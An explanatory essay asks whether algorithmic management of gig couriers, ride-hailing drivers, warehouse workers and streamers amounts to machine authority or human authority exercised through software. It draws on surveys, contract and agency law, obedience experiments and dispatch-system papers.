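# Do algorithmic bosses exercise machine authority, or human authority by proxy?

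## What a boss does, and what the software does instead

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning tasks, setting pay, monitoring and rating workers, and sometimes dismissing them. Researchers first studied it on the ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft in the mid-2010s, and firms now use forms of it in warehouses, factories, shops and offices. It is about as natural to say that these workers have a machine for a boss as to say that their boss is a company, like anyone else's, and that the software is its new tool.

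Nadia, an invented courier, delivers restaurant meals by bicycle for a platform, a company that matches customers with workers through an app. The platform counts her as self-employed. At 11:40 on a Friday the app offers her £4.10 to deliver an order from a noodle bar 900 metres away, with fifteen seconds to accept. She can only roughly place the drop-off on the map, and she doesn't know why the same trip paid £4.85 last week. She accepts. The kitchen is running behind, so she waits eighteen minutes, and the customer, whose noodles are cold, gives her two stars. Her rating is the average of her last hundred scores. The two stars replace an old five, so her rating drops from 4.61 to 4.58, below the platform's minimum of 4.60. She makes four more deliveries, which nobody rates. At 16:05 she sees a notice on the screen that her account is closed. Platforms call this deactivation, and it ends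 her work. She writes to the support address and within a second receives a message thanking her for getting in touch. She has talked to a cook and five customers that day but has seen nobody from the company.

Most of this matches documented practice. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) described the fifteen-second window on Uber, and drivers who emailed the company to explain why they had refused a ride and often heard nothing back. The hard cut-off at 4.60 is a simplification, because a low rating on Uber and Lyft could lead to a review or to immediate deactivation.

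### The functions of a manager

In 1979, before there were apps, the economist Richard Edwards sorted what employers do to control work into three functions. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) used his scheme to organise the research on software that manages workers. Direction means specifying what a worker must do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. Evaluation means checking the work, correcting mistakes and finding the people who fall short. Discipline, for Edwards, covers both punishment and reward. Since a bonus and a closed account feel rather different to a bicycle courier, it is clearer to separate reward from discipline and count four functions: direct, evaluate, reward and discipline.

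Kellogg and colleagues found two techniques in each of Edwards's categories. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or choose and by recommending what to do next. They evaluate workers by recording and rating them, and discipline workers by replacing or rewarding them. Nadia encountered several of these before lunch, including restriction (the blurred map and the fifteen seconds) and rating (the stars).

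The term "algorithmic management" comes from Lee and colleagues, who interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers and read drivers' forums and the companies' announcements. They found that a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers because software handled the matching, the map of high-price areas and the scoring. They defined algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional devices that support the algorithms in practice. People tend to quote only the first half of this definition, which leaves out the institutional devices and describes the algorithm as doing the managing. Kellogg and colleagues instead describe employers as the ones who manage, using algorithms, so researchers' descriptions already differ on who Nadia's boss is.

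The number of the four functions that software performs varies a good deal by workplace. On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, it helps perform all of them. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the European Commission and the International Labour Organization, describes software that allocates trips, tracks speed and braking by satellite positioning, and lets couriers with high ratings book the good shifts first. Platforms for freelance professionals keep people more involved. When a client is hiring on Upwork, software may only draw up a shortlist of three to five names, and a human specialist helps the client choose. Software can still monitor the work, since a programmer paid by the hour can switch on a "work diary" that counts keystrokes and takes six screenshots an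 hour at random moments.

Warehouses still have human managers. *Algorithmic Management*, a review article, reports that these managers encourage and discipline workers when the software prompts them to, and one study of Amazon found that management consisted of "executing decisions based on data analytics". A warehouse worker therefore gets a warning from a person, though that person may have had little to do with the decision. In ordinary firms, the software mostly draws up the rota.

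Baiocco and colleagues argued that software could not take over a boss's whole job, at least in regular workplaces. They worked from the French engineer Henri Fayol's 1916 list of managerial functions: planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling. Software can carry out large parts of the last four wherever someone can put the problem into numbers. But planning means choosing the strategy and the rules, and they held that only a general artificial intelligence, which in 2022 they considered science fiction, could do that without people. They added that even the most automated platforms need people to design and repair the software and to deal with cases the rules don't cover.

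This argument is conceptual. The researchers did not measure how much of the managing people still do, and their premise about what machines can do may be out of date. The argument also appears to conflict with the work it builds on. In 2021 the sociologist Alex Wood proposed a scale of automation adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At the second-highest level, software directs, evaluates and disciplines workers without needing a manager, although a manager can still overrule it. At the highest level, no manager can overrule it. Wood put ride-hailing platforms at the second-highest level, but Baiocco and colleagues replied that nothing in practice reaches that level.

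Wood largely agrees with Baiocco and colleagues about what happens at Uber, but they differ over who counts as a manager. Wood looked for the person who would once have supervised the driver and found no one in that role. Baiocco and colleagues also counted the engineers and executives. By that definition, Nadia's platform has plenty of human managers, though none of them ever deals with her.

### How common the tools are

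The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) provides the first representative figures on firms in several countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms had any of fifteen kinds of tool: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm with at least one counted as an adopter. The OECD's policy brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of firms in the United States were adopters, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

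The OECD attributes these high numbers to its broad definition. A firm whose only tool is a program for shift schedules counts the same as one that scores its staff every minute, and the tools need not involve AI. The narrower figures are more relevant to Nadia's situation. In the European countries, 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. In Japan, 11% had evaluation tools. Across all six countries, 14% had software for sanctioning poor performance, against 23% for rewarding good performance. The United States is the exception, with adoption around 90% for evaluation as for everything else. So most firms outside the United States don't use software, even in part, for the function that ended Nadia's job.

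Surveys of workers give still lower numbers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one across the European Union in 2024 and 2025, with 70,316 respondents according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the Centre's report, found that 24% of workers had their schedules allocated automatically and 21% their tasks. Only 2% were under strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management. These figures are consistent with the OECD's, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses one tool on anybody, while a worker is counted only if the software is used on her. Counting workers is the better way to judge who governs people at work, and it suggests that days like Nadia's are still rare.

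The managers in the OECD survey mostly liked the tools. About 60% thought their own decisions had improved, for reasons that included more information, more speed and more autonomy. The reported gain in autonomy is some evidence against the view that software has displaced the human boss. But the survey relied on managers' accounts of themselves, and it covered only those who still had the job, so it would have missed any whom the software had replaced.

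Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. Difficulty following the logic of the software's output and poor protection of workers' health came next, both at 27%. Someone may still be accountable for a wrong decision, but some managers, like Nadia and others whom the system manages, are unsure who. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some measure for governing the tools, most often written guidelines, so evidently guidelines don't always make it clear who is accountable.

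### Authority, power and acting for someone else

Some of the argument over algorithmic bosses is about the meaning of words such as "authority" and "power". Authority is a recognised right to give orders and to expect others to follow them. A referee, for example, has authority over players on the pitch but not elsewhere. Power is the ability to change what others do or what happens to them, with or without any right to do so, which is why a mugger has power but no authority.

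Domination means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Suppose Nadia's rating had stayed at 4.9 all year and her account had stayed open. She would still have been dominated if the company could have closed the account on any day, for any reason or none.

Last, a principal is the party on whose behalf something is done, and an agent is the party that does it, as a house seller is the principal of her estate agent. (Engineers also use "agent" for an AI program that carries out tasks by itself. The older meaning is the one that matters for Nadia.)

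These terms allow two descriptions of her Friday. On the first, she was under human authority by proxy. Software delivered the orders, but they served goals that people had set, under a right that people held and could withdraw. People at the company decided that a customer's rating should count against the courier even when the kitchen was slow. They set the minimum at 4.60 and decided that a courier who fell below it should lose her account without a hearing. The software applied their policy to her, much as a parking meter applies the council's policy.

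On the second description she was under machine authority, meaning that the goals and force of the orders no longer depended on anyone who could change or withdraw them. A defender of this description would point out that no person offered her the noodle delivery, priced the trip or closed the account. Possibly nobody at the company knew she existed. Baiocco and colleagues noted that where a system infers its rules from data, the people who run it may not know what those rules are, and they would learn little from the numerical weights inside a dispatch program. All of this may be true of Nadia's platform without meeting the definition, because an executive who can't explain why a trip paid £4.10 may still be able to order a flat rate of £5 from Monday.

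Nadia cannot settle the matter from her phone, either. Baiocco and colleagues also observed that a worker facing an opaque system may be unable to tell whether an algorithm or a human boss made a particular decision. A clerk in another city may have looked at her file at 16:04 and pressed a button, so the fact that she saw nobody is weak evidence for either description.

*Principles of Algorithmic Management* (Stark and Vanden Broeck, 2024) rejects the choice of "either human or machine" and treats management as something that configurations of people and machines do together. It also denies that ratings amount to a supervisory hierarchy. Nadia's case supports this, since the customer who set off her dismissal was neither her superior nor an employee of the company. The account seems right about how the work gets coordinated, but it leaves open whether some members of the configuration can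 change how the others operate. A description that attributes the action equally to the customer and the company will miss that the company can abolish scoring, while the customer can only lower a score.

Even if the software is only acting for the company, that doesn't by itself show that it has no authority. A human middle manager acts for the company too. Imagine that Nadia worked from a depot, under a supervisor who handed out the orders and sacked her at 4.58. He didn't choose the threshold and may think it stupid, but his own boss checks that he enforces it. Most people would still say that he had authority over her, delegated from above. Equally, the fact that the software gives orders doesn't show that the authority is its own, because the supervisor gives orders too, and his authority is delegated.

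Four narrower questions separate the two descriptions better. No single source groups them this way, but there is existing research on each.

1. Why does the order bind? Nadia may obey because she signed a contract, because she fears losing the account, or because she thinks the app is entitled to tell her what to do.
2. Whose goal does the order serve? Someone wanted fast deliveries, or cheap ones, and that person's aim may or may not be what the software now pursues.
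3. Who decides the case? If the clerk at 16:04 exists, it matters whether he read the file or only pressed the button.
4. Who can withdraw the system? This means stopping it, changing it or replacing it, and being able to do so in practice as well as on paper.

At the same company, some answers may point to human authority and others to machine authority. A company might set the goal and keep the power to turn the software off while no person decides any individual case, which is roughly how Nadia's Friday looks from the outside. Or a person might review every dismissal at a company that could no longer operate for a day without the software. The second company involves people in more decisions, but it may be closer to machine authority.

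## Why the software's orders bind: contract, sanction and belief

Nadia's contract, her fear of losing the account and any belief she has in the app's right to give orders may all influence her at once, and she may not know which one makes her obey. Separating them is still useful because a company could lose one of these sources of control and keep the others.

### Contract

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, the economist Simon (1951) distinguished a sales contract from an employment contract. In a sale, the two sides settle in advance what each will hand over. A plumber agrees to fit a particular boiler for £900, and if the customer then wants a radiator moved, the two have to bargain again. In employment, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later from an agreed range. By Simon's definition, the employer has authority over the worker when the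 worker accepts the employer's choice.

In his model, x is the task and w is the wage. The employer's satisfaction is f₁(x) − a₁w and the worker's is f₂(x) + a₂w, where a₁ and a₂ measure how much each cares about money. A sales contract fixes both x and w at the start, while an employment contract fixes w and a set of permitted tasks, and the employer picks x from that set once she knows more about what she needs.

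Suppose a café owner can't tell on Monday whether Friday will be busy. Counter work will be worth £120 to her on a busy day and £60 on a quiet one, while kitchen work is worth £90 either way. If the odds are even, fixing either task in advance is worth £90 on average. Choosing on the day gets her £120 or £90, an average of £105, so the right to choose is worth £15 to her. To the worker, counter work is £4 worse than kitchen work, and she would expect to do it half the time, so giving the owner that right costs her £2 on average. Compared with a contract for kitchen work alone, any rise in the wage between £2 and £15 leaves them both better off. But if the owner also wanted the right to send the worker up a ladder to clear the gutters, and the worker would pay £100 to avoid that, they would do better to leave gutters out of the contract. The worker's consent therefore limits authority in Simon's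 sense from the start.

*Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (Raith, 2021) formalised the same contrast, along with related arguments by the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson. When people trade labour one job at a time, they bargain over each action, and no work gets done unless they agree. Employment gives the entrepreneur the authority to choose the action. Raith found that employment becomes the more efficient arrangement as the "quasi-rent" grows, which is roughly what the two sides would lose if they had to deal with someone else.

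On paper, Nadia is like the plumber. Each offer names a price and a trip, and she can decline it by letting the fifteen seconds run out. Once she accepts the noodle order she has to deliver it, but she never promised to accept it. Simon's account therefore explains little of why she said yes at £4.10. It fits a salaried warehouse picker much better, since he has agreed to fetch whatever he is sent for, and a scanner now shows him which items to fetch.

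In both cases the other party to the contract is a company. Simon's employer has to choose the task, but the model doesn't require her to choose it personally. She could leave the choice to a foreman, a printed rota or a dispatch program, and the worker's duty would be the same, because he promised the company that he would do the tasks it selected.

Wu (2025), in *The New Architecture of Control*, takes the opposite view. Wu analyses Uber's system as layers of data, model, decision and feedback, and concludes that the defining feature of platform labour markets is "the relocation of managerial authority from human supervisors to algorithmic systems". It is hard to dispute that software now does the supervising, but the right to give orders has not moved to the software. Human supervisors held that right on the company's behalf, and the company took it back when it replaced them.

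American law draws this line quite sharply. In law, an agent acts under a principal's control and can affect the principal's legal position. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow, is a summary of this area of law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. Under its commentary on section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is an instrumentality of the people who use it. A depot supervisor who sacks Nadia is an agent. He owes duties to the company, he can exceed his authority, and in some circumstances she could sue him personally. The program that closes her account is legally an instrument of the company, more like the supervisor's telephone than the supervisor.

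The commentary is not a statute, and two decades ago its drafters limited the point to programs "at present". They were also answering the legal question of who should be responsible for what a program does. A court could keep treating software as a tool, like a telephone, long after its owners had lost the ability to direct it.

Some of the people behind the software may work for another company, not the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. He claims the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because, by Mobley's account, they had let it reject candidates,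 a job employers traditionally do themselves. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

In Judge Lin's theory, the agent is Workday, the company, and not its screening program, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement. But the ruling complicates the idea that there is a single human boss behind the machine. If Nadia's platform rented its rating system from a vendor, the people who decided how to weigh a late delivery might work for one firm and the people who decided to dismiss couriers at 4.60 for another. *Mobley* concerns hiring, and a court might treat orders to existing workers differently, but the split between vendor and employer would be the same.

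### Companies with no human members

A contract with a company leads back to people only if the company has people in it. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might allow a company with none. He proposed using a limited liability company, or LLC, which can own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name. An LLC's owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out how it is run. In Bayern's scheme, a founder sets up an LLC, writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program determines, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The program still has no legal rights of its own, but the company does, and nobody is left who is entitled to change its instructions.

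Many state statutes pose an obvious obstacle because they dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often ninety days. Bayern argued that under some statutes the operating agreement could override that rule. Critics doubted that a court would read a law about companies and their members as allowing a company with none. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the scheme workable and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that such companies would appeal to criminals, and that states would be slow to ban them because states compete to register businesses. Both professors were writing about what the statutes permit, and the companies they described are hypothetical.

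Wyoming came closest to putting the idea into law. In 2021 it passed an act for decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups run partly through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The act let such an organisation register as an LLC and describe itself as "algorithmically managed". It also required the underlying programs to be updatable. Such an organisation still has members, so the act allowed software to manage a company with human owners behind it, which is roughly the arrangement Nadia's platform already has.

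Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. These laws may do little to stop Bayern's scheme, in which the program doesn't need legal personhood because the company already has it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address the scheme more directly, since it would also bar an AI system from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

If Nadia worked for a company with no members, the contractual part of the answer would change, because the right to give her orders would belong to an entity that nobody owned and nobody was entitled to redirect. The company's authority would not become human just because a legislature might abolish it or a court dissolve it. A legislature could also take away a human employer's right to give orders, and nobody infers from this that human employers have no authority. If such powers were enough to rule out machine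 authority, it would be impossible by definition. A more useful question is whether anyone connected with the company can alter the orders, and in Bayern's version, at least on paper, nobody can.

### Sanction

Nadia's contract leaves her free to refuse work, so the threat of losing the account probably explains what she did on Friday better than the contract does. The software appears to carry out this threat by itself.

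A program changes the database entry for Nadia, a courier, from "active" to "closed". Other programs check that entry before they offer her a delivery, and they now skip her. The software does nothing else, but this hurts her because the company has the customers and the agreements with restaurants, so a courier whom it skips has nothing to deliver. Customers' payments also go into the company's account, and the company pays the couriers from it. Nadia needs that income for rent, whereas if she had a better job starting on Monday, the closure would be a minor annoyance.

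Lower pay reaches her the same way. A program calculated £4.10, down from £4.85 last week, but the figure matters only because the company pays it. If the directors told the finance department to pay every courier £5 a trip, and to go on paying those scoring below 4.60, the price on the screen would be wrong and the closing notice would have no effect. Whether the directors could do this in practice is a harder question, because the company's other systems all rely on the same database. It is part of the question of who can withdraw the software.

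In a warehouse, where a human manager still delivers the penalty, the software's score may not be final. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), which draws on two years of ethnographic research with Amazon warehouse workers, including interviews with sixteen of them, reports that the tracking system's record of someone's work could differ from the work they had done, and that people had to resolve the difference. A manager who can do that can also let a bad score pass. Nadia's platform may have no one who can, though some laws now require someone in that role. Removing the manager makes the penalty more certain but doesn't change whose money is at stake.

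Software may, however, change how workers react to the penalty. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. They recruited 382 players as workers and gave each three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's figure watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

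The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of manager. Some had a skilled fellow player. Some had a program that scored how fast they moved through the steps towards a pickaxe, using principles that people had set. Others had a program that the researchers had trained on crowdworkers' ratings of game videos. The rest had a human manager who saw the first program's recommendation before deciding.

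| Manager | Average pay per round | Share of ratings "advanced" | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – |
| Human with the program's advice | 26 cents | 31% | No clear difference |
| Program using set principles | 18 cents | 1% | No clear difference |
| Program trained on video ratings | 11 cents | 1% | Both lower |

Workers under the program with set principles earned about 40% less than those under a human, but Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation or perceived fairness. Workers under human managers felt unfairly treated when their rating fell below their opinion of themselves, a link that was weaker under this program. The researchers suggest that people are slower to see disrespect in an impersonal system, and they warn of "silent exploitation", in which an employer pays less without causing the usual resentment.

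The result is striking, but a little less so than the title. The workers under the program earned less than another group, whom they never met and couldn't talk to, but nobody in the experiment had their pay cut. The contrast between the two programs is also weaker than it looks. The estimated drop in motivation was 0.07 for the program with set principles (margin of error from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05) and 0.14 for the harsher one (margin of error from a drop of 0.01 to a drop of 0.26). These ranges overlap so much that the milder program may have done some harm too. The workers were mostly young men who play Minecraft, and they worked for about forty minutes.

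If the finding holds up in real jobs, it would give employers a reason to like software and workers a reason to be wary of it, but it would not show that the software had sanctions of its own. Dong and colleagues chose the managers, fixed the three rates of pay and provided the money. The program decided who got which rate, and it awarded less than the human managers did, so it had a large effect on earnings. Its role was roughly that of a strict supervisor with no budget. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation (2025)* similarly argues that AI supervisors in general have a purely instrumental stake in the work, which reflects the employer's stake in having a productive workforce.

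### Belief

People often do more at work than their contract and the threat of punishment can explain. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in a factory and found his fellow workers absorbed in beating their quotas. He thought neither coercion nor the extra money fully explained this. The workers had turned the quota into a game, which relieved their boredom and got the company more work out of them. Workers might likewise follow an app's instructions because doing so has come to seem normal or right.

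One way to test for this is to remove the sanction and see who still obeys. Suri, Gächter and Kube did this in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (2026) with 977 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw twenty ten-cent coins on a screen, and one disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to press only after a minus sign had turned into a plus, which took twelve seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Participants knew that breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Half of them read that another user of the recruitment site had chosen the rule, and half read that ChatGPT had.

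Of those who thought a person had chosen the rule, 63.9% followed it, compared with 64.3% of those who thought ChatGPT had. The researchers had predicted that people would obey the human more. They had some reason to, because participants felt much closer to a fellow user (5.7 on an eleven-point scale) than to ChatGPT (3.9), but this difference in closeness had no detectable effect on how many obeyed.

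This result more likely shows that people accept rules, more or less regardless of where the rules come from, than that they already accept a machine as an authority. Nearly two-thirds obeyed the human in the comparison, though he was a stranger with no standing to tell anyone what to do. Participants also said they would be readier to comply if more of the others complied or disapproved of cheating, which suggests that the pressure came from other people. The rule itself was written by the economists who were running and paying for the experiment, not by ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT in a hundred separate chats whether it would impose the rule, and the answer was yes in 45.

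People seem to obey software less than a human boss when the order is to harm someone. Four experiments published in 2023, with 1,701 participants in total, tested obedience to unethical instructions. In the first, people played a human-resources officer who had to recommend a salary cut for an employee who was a single parent. After they proposed a figure, their supervisor told them to cut $4,151 on the grounds that single parents miss more work. For half of them, the supervisor was a senior colleague. For the other half, it was a computer program, which they read would also evaluate their performance and decide on their promotion. People moved 31% of the way from their first figure to the supervisor's when the supervisor was human, and 24% when it was a program.

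In the fourth experiment, participants believed they were recommending a bonus in real money for a partner, whom the researchers described as an unemployed single parent. The supervisor told them to make it eight cents. They moved 40% of the way to that figure for a human supervisor and 29% for an AI. In the third experiment, when the researchers described the human supervisor as short on empathy and poor at thinking ahead, people obeyed him no more than they obeyed the AI (26% against 27%). So people obeyed the ordinary human boss partly because they believed he could weigh the matter up. Yet in the second experiment, describing the AI as able to feel emotions didn't raise obedience to it.

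Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also followed ethical recommendations less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. They traced the gap to lower "evaluation apprehension", meaning that people worried less about what a program would think of them. Compliance rose when the AI seemed more human, or when the participant tended to see human qualities in things. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 result about an AI with emotions, and the two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to explain the discrepancy.

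In these experiments, people obeyed software about as much as they obeyed other people when the rule was harmless, and less when morality was involved. This is some evidence against the idea that machines have a special psychological power over workers. It doesn't show that software has little influence, since a fair number of people in every experiment did what it told them.

Even equal obedience wouldn't establish machine authority, because a worker may follow an app exactly as she would a supervisor on the assumption that the same company is behind both. To test for machine authority, an experimenter would have to make the software's orders conflict with its owner's. Suppose the company told its couriers that it had abolished the fifteen-second rule, but the app kept displaying the countdown and everyone knew there was no penalty for ignoring it. Couriers who still obeyed because they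 thought the app was entitled to set a countdown would be treating its orders as binding without the company's backing. If they stopped, their obedience had depended on the company. None of the experiments above included such a conflict.

### Brokers who speak for the algorithm

*Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents how agencies in China instil beliefs about a streaming platform's algorithm in the live-streamers they recruit and manage. The streamers sing, dance or chat on camera for tips from viewers, and their income depends heavily on whether the platform's recommendation system shows them to anyone. The researchers spent nine months of 2023 in three agencies in Beijing and Changsha, and interviewed 24 streamers, 7 former streamers and 13 agency staff.

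Agency staff admitted among themselves that they didn't know how the recommendation system worked. One manager called the process "highly random". His agency signed up many newcomers, spent little on each, and put its resources into the few whom the system happened to favour. But the agencies told streamers that the algorithm was fair, that it rewarded effort, and that anyone could succeed by streaming long enough with good enough lights. Seven streamers remembered hearing during their induction that the algorithm "doesn't care who you are".

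The agencies turned this story into instructions to stream at least three times a week, be excited in the first five minutes, and not wear the same outfit twice in a fortnight. Managers checked the lighting and background of people who streamed from home, and gave warnings. The agencies also sold or rented out much of what the algorithm supposedly rewarded, including a microphone for 4,000 yuan that cost about 2,500 elsewhere. One man spent 10,000 yuan on a camera on his agency's advice. When his ranking didn't change, the agency suggested that his make-up might be the problem.

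Contract and sanction explain little of the streamers' obedience. Streamers could broadcast without an agency, and leaving one usually cost about a month's pay. An agency executive told the researchers that streamers who believed in the algorithm would "work hard for free", with no need for strict management. Many streamers blamed themselves when viewers didn't come.

The recommendation system did not order the streamer to smile through her exhaustion. People at the agency guessed that it favoured smiling, presented the guess as the algorithm's requirement and made money from the result. It probably feels to her much like working for a machine, but the authority over her is human. It is exercised less honestly than in Nadia's case, because Nadia's company at least owned the software in whose name it dismissed her. Workers' own reports of being ruled by an algorithm are therefore poor evidence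 that they are, since they may be repeating what a manager has told them.

The agencies' account was partly true. The recommendation system did decide who got an audience, and the agencies could neither control nor predict it. That power lay with the platforms, and Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which Douyin, one of the largest, promoted a similar story of fairness and reward for effort through its official accounts. The study has weaknesses. The agencies helped the researchers find interviewees, and one member of the team had done analytical work for several agencies, of a kind that is usually paid, and had received a job offer from one. The interviews with people who had left the industry are a partial check on any resulting bias.

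One of those former streamers is the closest case in this research to an algorithm governing someone through belief alone. She fell out with her agency after six months and left, but kept streaming for another six months because she still believed that the system rewarded effort. During that time she had no manager to please and no agency taking a share. She gave up when her income kept falling.

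## Where the software's goals come from

The streamer who kept performing for six months without an agency was mistaken about what the recommendation system rewarded, and her agency had only been guessing. But the engineers who build such a system have to make it reward something. This is its objective function, the quantity that people build or train a program to make as large or as small as possible. Dispatch programs, which pick the courier for each delivery, also have objective functions, and it is possible to trace one back from a courier's phone to the people who chose it.

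### From the boardroom to the phone

Suppose the directors of a delivery platform in Dublin think they are losing customers because the food arrives late and cold. They want the company to deliver faster without losing money. This business aim is too vague to program, so a manager turns it into a measurable target: couriers should reach the restaurant within eight minutes on average, at no more than a certain cost per order. She chooses minutes to pickup because the app records them reliably. But the directors wanted the food to arrive hot, and her target doesn't account for slow kitchens like the one that spoiled Nadia's Friday.

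An engineer then writes the objective function:

Score = fee − courier's pay − λ × minutes to pickup

For each order, the program scores every nearby courier and offers the job to the one with the highest score. The formula includes the fee the customer pays for delivery and λ (lambda), the number of euros the company would give up to have the courier arrive a minute sooner. The engineer left out how much work each courier has had, so a courier who has had no work all afternoon scores the same as one who has just finished her tenth delivery.

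An order comes in with a €10 fee. Courier A would cost €5.00 and is 4 minutes away, while courier B would cost €4.20 and is 9 minutes away.

| λ | Courier A's score | Courier B's score | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.60 | 4.90 | B |
| 0.16 | 4.36 | 4.36 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 4.20 | 4.00 | A |

B is 80 cents cheaper and five minutes slower, so she loses the job if the company values a minute at more than 16 cents. An employee sets that value, λ, perhaps by trying several in a simulation until the average pickup time falls below eight minutes. If the employee raises λ from 0.10 to 0.20, B loses this job and probably many others, and she could win this one back only if her pay fell below €4.00. Neither courier sees λ or the other's figures, so B may well conclude that the app is biased against her.

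The 9 minutes is also an estimate, from a statistical model fitted to past trips. Here the staff choose the data and the type of model, but not any particular result. If most of those trips were by moped, the model will underestimate how long bicycles take. In the last step, the order reaches the phone as a price, a restaurant and a countdown, with no reasons given.

So several people made choices that decided who would work, though none of them chose A or B. The order still serves a cruder version of a goal that people set. The directors wanted hot food, and their staff compromised on short pickups. The directors could tell the staff to make a different compromise.

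### When the program learns the weights

In the Dublin example a person picks λ. Larger platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. The resulting rule for what to do in each situation is called its policy. Several ride-hailing and delivery firms have described their systems in technical papers, which show fairly precisely what the staff still choose. The firms measured the gains they report themselves, so those figures deserve some caution.

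*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the dispatch system of the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. Its score for a possible match resembles the Dublin one. It adds the fare to the future value of having the driver at the destination, subtracts a penalty for something like pickup distance, and multiplies the result by the chance that the trip will be completed. Each of the three parts has a weight. The program learns the future values from incoming orders. Staff no longer have to pick the weights, but they do have to name an objective, such as total driver income. An optimiser then searches in simulation for the combination of weights that does best on that objective.

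In live tests, the system raised total driver income by over 1.3%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the gains came mostly from the larger cities, and that results in the smallest markets were flat or slightly worse. It also points out that reinforcement learning only estimates future value, while a conventional algorithm does the matching.

Lyft's dispatch system also keeps learning as requests come in. According to Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, the company's software pairs waiting riders with free drivers every few seconds, so as to make the total weight of the matches as large as possible. Staff used to choose the weights. Since 2021 a program has calculated them from a running estimate of what a free driver at each place and time will go on to earn. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am earns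 $300 that day and another earns $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is $225. Leaving aside cancellations and a discount for time, the weight of a trip is

fare + value of the destination − value of the starting point

For a driver in a spot worth $100, a $20 trip to a suburb worth $70 has a weight of −10, while a $12 trip to a centre worth $120 has a weight of 32. So the program would favour the cheaper trip. Nobody at Lyft wrote a rule in favour of city centres, and at 3 am the suburb might have the higher learned value.

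Azagirre and colleagues say more than once that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself. They rejected deep learning, which uses large neural networks, because it was not transparent enough for such a critical part of the business. By their account, the new system cut the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver by 13% and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

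They say the system maximises drivers' long-term earnings, but they define the reward as the driver's earnings in one place and as the trip fare in another. Both definitions produce the same matches if drivers always get a fixed share of the fare. If the share varies, a program rewarded for fares could send drivers on trips that pay Lyft well but pay the drivers badly, even though nobody had decided that it should. The paper's table of results gives figures for unavailable drivers, cancellations, ratings and revenue, but not for drivers' earnings.

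The closest real counterpart to the Dublin λ is the standard weight for speed in the objective function of DoorDash, an American food-delivery company. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, trained a policy to adjust that weight separately for each store, about every twenty seconds. The policy takes in the number of outstanding deliveries, the scarcity of couriers and how long couriers are waiting at the store. It then multiplies the standard weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A higher weight gets orders out faster, while a lower one favors giving one courier several orders at once.

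If the Dublin company bought such a policy and set its standard λ at 0.15, the adjusted value would range from 0.12 to 0.18. The policy's choice of setting would then determine who got the job: courier A at the two highest settings, courier B at the other three. With a standard λ of 0.10, the range would be 0.08 to 0.12, and B would get the job whatever the policy had learned. The staff's choice of standard λ would therefore determine how much the policy could affect who got the job.

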